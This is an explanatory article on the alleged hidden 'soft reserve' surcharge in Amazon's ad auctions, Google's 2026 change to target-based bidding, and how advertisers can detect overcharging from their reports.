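On 31 August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states filed a consumer-protection lawsuit against Amazon in a federal court in Seattle. The FTC alleges that Amazon told advertisers the winner pays one cent more than the next-highest bidder, but from 2019 added an undisclosed surcharge that it called a "soft reserve price" internally. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

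PPC Land describes the alleged method from the 181-page complaint. Amazon's system first ranks the ads by bid and relevance and calculates the price that a generalised second-price auction would produce. It then applies the soft reserve, which can raise that price as far as the winner's own bid. For Sponsored Products, Amazon's largest ad format, the complaint gives these figures:

| Period | Alleged share of clicks for which advertisers paid their own bid |
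|---|---|
| September–October 2020 | 4% |
| 2021 | 30% to 40% |
| 2022 | 70% |
| October–November 2023 | 52% to 64% |
| 2024 | 79.1% |

The figures come from different internal documents, which may explain the dip in 2023. They also do not measure how much advertisers overpaid, because a winner that pays $10 instead of $9.90 counts the same as one that pays $10 instead of $6. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) puts the total surcharge at more than $20 billion, but the first public version of the complaint left out the average surcharge rates.

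The plaintiffs have since filed a version with fewer redactions, as Newsroom America's *FTC and 22 States Reveal Unredacted Details in Amazon Ads Auction-Rigging Case* (2026) reported on 5 November. According to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*, one of the new allegations is that Amazon secretly raised prices by as much as 250% to bring in another $87 million worldwide. The 250% is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the increase on a typical click.

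The complaint also alleges that advertisers could not check their prices. Amazon does not itemise charges by click, and its automatic adjustments can raise some bids by up to 900%, so an advertiser may not know what bid it entered. According to the complaint, some advertisers still noticed a sudden change after Amazon's auction team effectively removed a limit on the surcharge on 10 December 2021. Within days, more than 20 agencies and advertisers had complained, and some agencies said prices looked close to those of a first-price auction. Amazon allegedly drafted a reply that blamed holiday shopping.

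### Amazon's reply

Amazon does not dispute that it uses soft reserves. It says these reserves estimate what a placement is worth and are common in the industry, and that no advertiser pays more than its bid. Its campaign tool has described the bid as a maximum since 2018. Amazon says the training materials with the older explanation reached few advertisers.

Amazon mainly argues that advertisers and their automated tools respond to results, whatever they have read about the auction. On active campaigns, 80% of bid changes came within a day of an earlier change. That shows frequent adjustment, but not that anyone had found the surcharge. Another of Amazon's examples is better evidence, though it is only one case. After one advertiser stopped bidding on some keywords, rivals' average bids fell from $15.96 to $2.74. In a second-price auction, those rivals would have paid less without changing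 their bids, so they seem to have acted as if they paid what they bid.

Amazon also reports that average winning bids fell by 50% from 2019 to 2024, while the average cost per click stayed flat after inflation. These figures imply that the typical charge at least doubled as a share of the winning bid, as it would if surcharges were growing. Amazon attributes the fall in bids to the greater weight it gives to relevance. Bids would also have fallen if advertisers had learned to bid less, and the averages are not enough to separate the two causes.

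Amazon estimates that advertisers saved more than $8 billion compared with an auction that ranks ads by bid alone. The FTC instead compares what Amazon charged with the second price that Amazon's system had already calculated. Both calculations could be correct, as PPC Land notes, but only the FTC's comparison is relevant to whether advertisers paid what Amazon had told them they would.

Evidence from another platform partly supports Amazon. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, studied a platform that switched from second-price to first-price rules. Bids fell after the switch, but not by enough given the competition each bidder faced. According to the complaint, Amazon itself began shading its bids aggressively as soon as a large outside exchange where it was a buyer moved to first-price rules. If so, at least one sophisticated bidder responds to the stated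 rules.

### What a bidder can learn from its reports

A campaign covers thousands of auctions, so an advertiser might detect over time what it cannot detect in a single auction. *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions* (Gans, 2026) models this for two kinds of report. Gans takes the alleged pricing rule as given and does not judge whether Amazon used it. He discloses that he has consulted for Amazon on unrelated matters.

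A flagged report marks every win where the advertiser was charged exactly what it bid. If rivals' bids can take any value, exact ties almost never happen, so a single flag is enough to refute the claim that the auction is second-price. An advertiser would usually see a flag by its second win at the 79.1% rate alleged for 2024, but would wait about 25 wins on average at the 4% rate alleged for 2020.

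An aggregate report gives only the share of auctions won and the average charge. At any fixed bid, a soft reserve then looks the same as a second-price auction with stronger rivals. For example, suppose an advertiser values a space at $10 and enters 100 auctions. In 20 of them, a rival bids $12. The other 80 differ between two possible markets:

| | Rivals bid $6, soft reserve of $9 | Rivals bid $9, no soft reserve |
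|---|---|---|
| Wins at a bid of $10 | 80 | 80 |
| Average charge | $9 | $9 |
| Profit | $80 | $80 |
| Wins at a bid of $8 | 80 | 0 |
| Average charge | $8 | None |
| Profit | $160 | $0 |

The advertiser can find out which market it is in only by lowering its bid. If it trusts the platform, it believes it is in the second market, where bidding $8 would mean giving up $80. It therefore keeps bidding $10, and every report it receives is consistent with its belief. In Gans's model, such an advertiser never finds out which market it is in, however long the campaign lasts.

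A little doubt may not protect an advertiser from large losses. An advertiser that suspects a soft reserve, but picks each bid to maximise its current profit, lowers its bid by at most an amount proportional to its doubt. Such a small cut reveals little, so the number of auctions it needs before it thinks a soft reserve more likely than not is at least proportional to 1/doubt. This minimum is ten times as high with 1% doubt as with 10% doubt. If rivals sometimes bid more than the advertiser's value, its expected total loss grows without limit, even though it eventually learns the truth. With flagged reports, the expected loss stays below a fixed amount for any initial belief and any length of campaign.

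In the model, Amazon's argument holds if reports include flags, but if they give only averages, it fails for any advertiser that believes the auction is second-price and bids accordingly. Real reports fall between the two, because averages over a finite number of clicks contain extra information. For instance, an average charge exactly equal to the bid reveals a soft reserve. Real bidding tools may also experiment more than the advertiser in the model, which would help them find lower bids.

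### Who gains when advertisers adjust

Zeithammer's *Soft Floors in Auctions* (2019) proves that the platform gains nothing from the soft reserve if all advertisers know about it and draw their values from the same distribution. For example, if two advertisers' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $10, the winner of a second-price auction pays the lower value, which averages $3.33. If the soft reserve is so high that the winner always pays its own bid, informed advertisers bid half their values. The higher value averages $6.67, so the winner again pays $3.33 on average.

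Among such advertisers, a soft reserve brings in extra money only until they have all adjusted. Amazon's claim that advertisers adjust is therefore hard to reconcile with an internal note, quoted in the complaint, that calls its pricing an "incredibly effective way to drive revenue". But real advertisers differ, and a soft reserve might earn more even from informed ones. In simulations with learning bidders, *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) found that soft reserves could raise revenue when values and click rates varied between searches. With one dominant bidder and one kind of search, soft reserves earned less than well-chosen ordinary reserves. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Why the Online Ad World Abandoned Soft-Floor Auctions*, display-ad exchanges gave up soft reserves because they were complicated and did not raise revenue.

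Partial adjustment also gives ad space to the wrong advertiser. If one advertiser values a space at $10 but has learned to bid $7, while another values it at $8 and still bids $8, the second wins and the market loses $2 of value. Gans shows that this kind of loss can persist after everyone has adjusted if the surcharge reaches some advertisers' bids but not others'. Disclosing the soft reserve gives advertisers back some of their surplus. Removing it also returns the space to the advertisers that value it most, and those that bid their values do not have to learn anything.

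### Google's change to target-based bidding

A platform can also change its autobidder without changing the auction. *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that between 17 and 27 August 2026, Google changed how it bids for campaigns that have a target CPA or target ROAS but are limited by budget. Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies* gives the example of a campaign with a $10 target CPA that has been delivering sales at $5 each. After the change, its cost per sale moves towards $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target.

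With a budget of $1,000 a day, this campaign's sales would fall from 200 to 100. The old behaviour was close to the solution of the constrained bidding problem described earlier, which is to buy only the cheaper sales when the budget is limited. The new autobidder tries to match the target cost even when it could buy sales for less.

Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says that the old behaviour confused advertisers, because a campaign that beat its target on a small budget could become less efficient when the advertiser raised the budget. Google says it wanted predictable results. It also says that the auction rules have not changed, that the autobidder still respects budgets, and that the change does not directly increase spending. The last point holds for the campaign above, which spends $1,000 either way. Google could still gain indirectly,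 because higher bids can raise other advertisers' prices and an advertiser that wants its 200 sales back may double its budget.

Poulain takes the change to show that the target is now a price the advertiser has agreed to pay. Rijo (2026), in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, objects that the change works in only one direction. Google's ads liaison told an interviewer that it would not help a campaign paying $125 per sale against a $100 target. This is less suspicious than it sounds, because the change concerns campaigns that bid low for lack of budget, and a campaign above its target has a different problem.

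The available data suggest that the effect was quick. Rijo (2026), in *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*, describes an analysis by Smarter Ecommerce, which manages Google ads for retailers. Before the change, the firm's median budget-limited campaign beat its ROAS target by about 20%. Three weeks after the change, that margin was gone. On an unchanged budget, sales value would fall by about a sixth. The firm's analysts agreed with Google's diagnosis of the problem but criticised the speed of the change. Their data cover only campaigns they can access.

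Google announced the change two months in advance and offered a tool for adjusting targets, so an attentive advertiser could avoid the loss. The advertiser in the example can enter $5 instead of $10, or switch to a strategy that spends the whole budget without a target. A loose target that once did no harm can now be expensive, so advertisers should enter the cost they want.

### What an advertiser can do

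The simplest check is to fix the bid, turn off automatic adjustments and divide the total cost by the number of clicks. If the average stays within a cent or two of the bid over hundreds of clicks, the advertiser is almost certainly paying its own bid. An average well below the bid does not rule out a smaller surcharge.

A stronger check compares two bids on similar traffic. In a second-price auction for one space, raising the bid from $8 to $10 wins extra auctions at prices between $8 and $10 and doesn't change the price of the others. Suppose the advertiser enters 10,000 auctions at each bid and pays per win. The lower bid wins 7,000 for $56,000, and the higher bid wins 8,000 for $80,000. The extra 1,000 wins cost $24 each, far above the $10 bid, so the higher bid must also have raised the price of the other wins. Allowing for chance, the true figure is between about $22 and $26. Gans proposes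 the same comparison as evidence in the Amazon dispute.

This check can give a false alarm when the platform sells several spaces at once. In the first section's search auction, moving from the lower space to the top one cost $22 per extra click, even though the platform added no surcharge. So the advertiser has to compare costs within the same position on the page, if the platform reports position.

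Advertisers who can set only a target have to vary their bids indirectly, by changing that target. *Google Ads Budget Or Bidding Targets For Search Campaigns Experiment* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google is testing a tool for this. In *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period* (Rijo, 2026), a Google product manager explains that bids on steady campaigns scale in proportion to a new target, without a learning period. Advertisers can use such a test to judge whether the extra sales are worth their cost, but to detect a surcharge they also need to know what the autobidder bid.

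To check the auctioneer and its bidding agent, advertisers need auction-level records that show the final bid after all adjustments, the charge and any reserve the platform applied. The smallest useful addition is Gans's own-bid flag, which shows whether the charge equalled the advertiser's own bid. A platform cannot object that the flag reveals a rival's bid, but it could avoid triggering the flag by charging $9.99 on a $10 bid. William Vickrey, who analysed second-price auctions in 1961, recommended showing the winner the runner-up's bid, but a dishonest seller could misstate that too. An outside auditor could catch this by checking whether the reported bid also appears in a rival's own records.

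Until platforms provide such records, advertisers may be able to get similar information from existing data. Amazon offers hourly results for each keyword and placement. If an hour has only one click, that hour's cost is the charge for the click, so an advertiser with fixed bids on rarely clicked keywords could build its own flagged report.

An independent bidding agent removes part of the conflict of interest. It can keep the advertiser's real target private and learn from the charges instead of relying on the stated rules. Its fee should not rise with spending, since that would give the agent the platform's incentive to increase spending. The agent still depends on the platform to report the charges and often the sales count, which platforms can distort, as the analysis of last-click credit showed. Where a platform accepts only a budget and a target, an outside agent can choose those numbers,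 but the platform's autobidder still places the bids.
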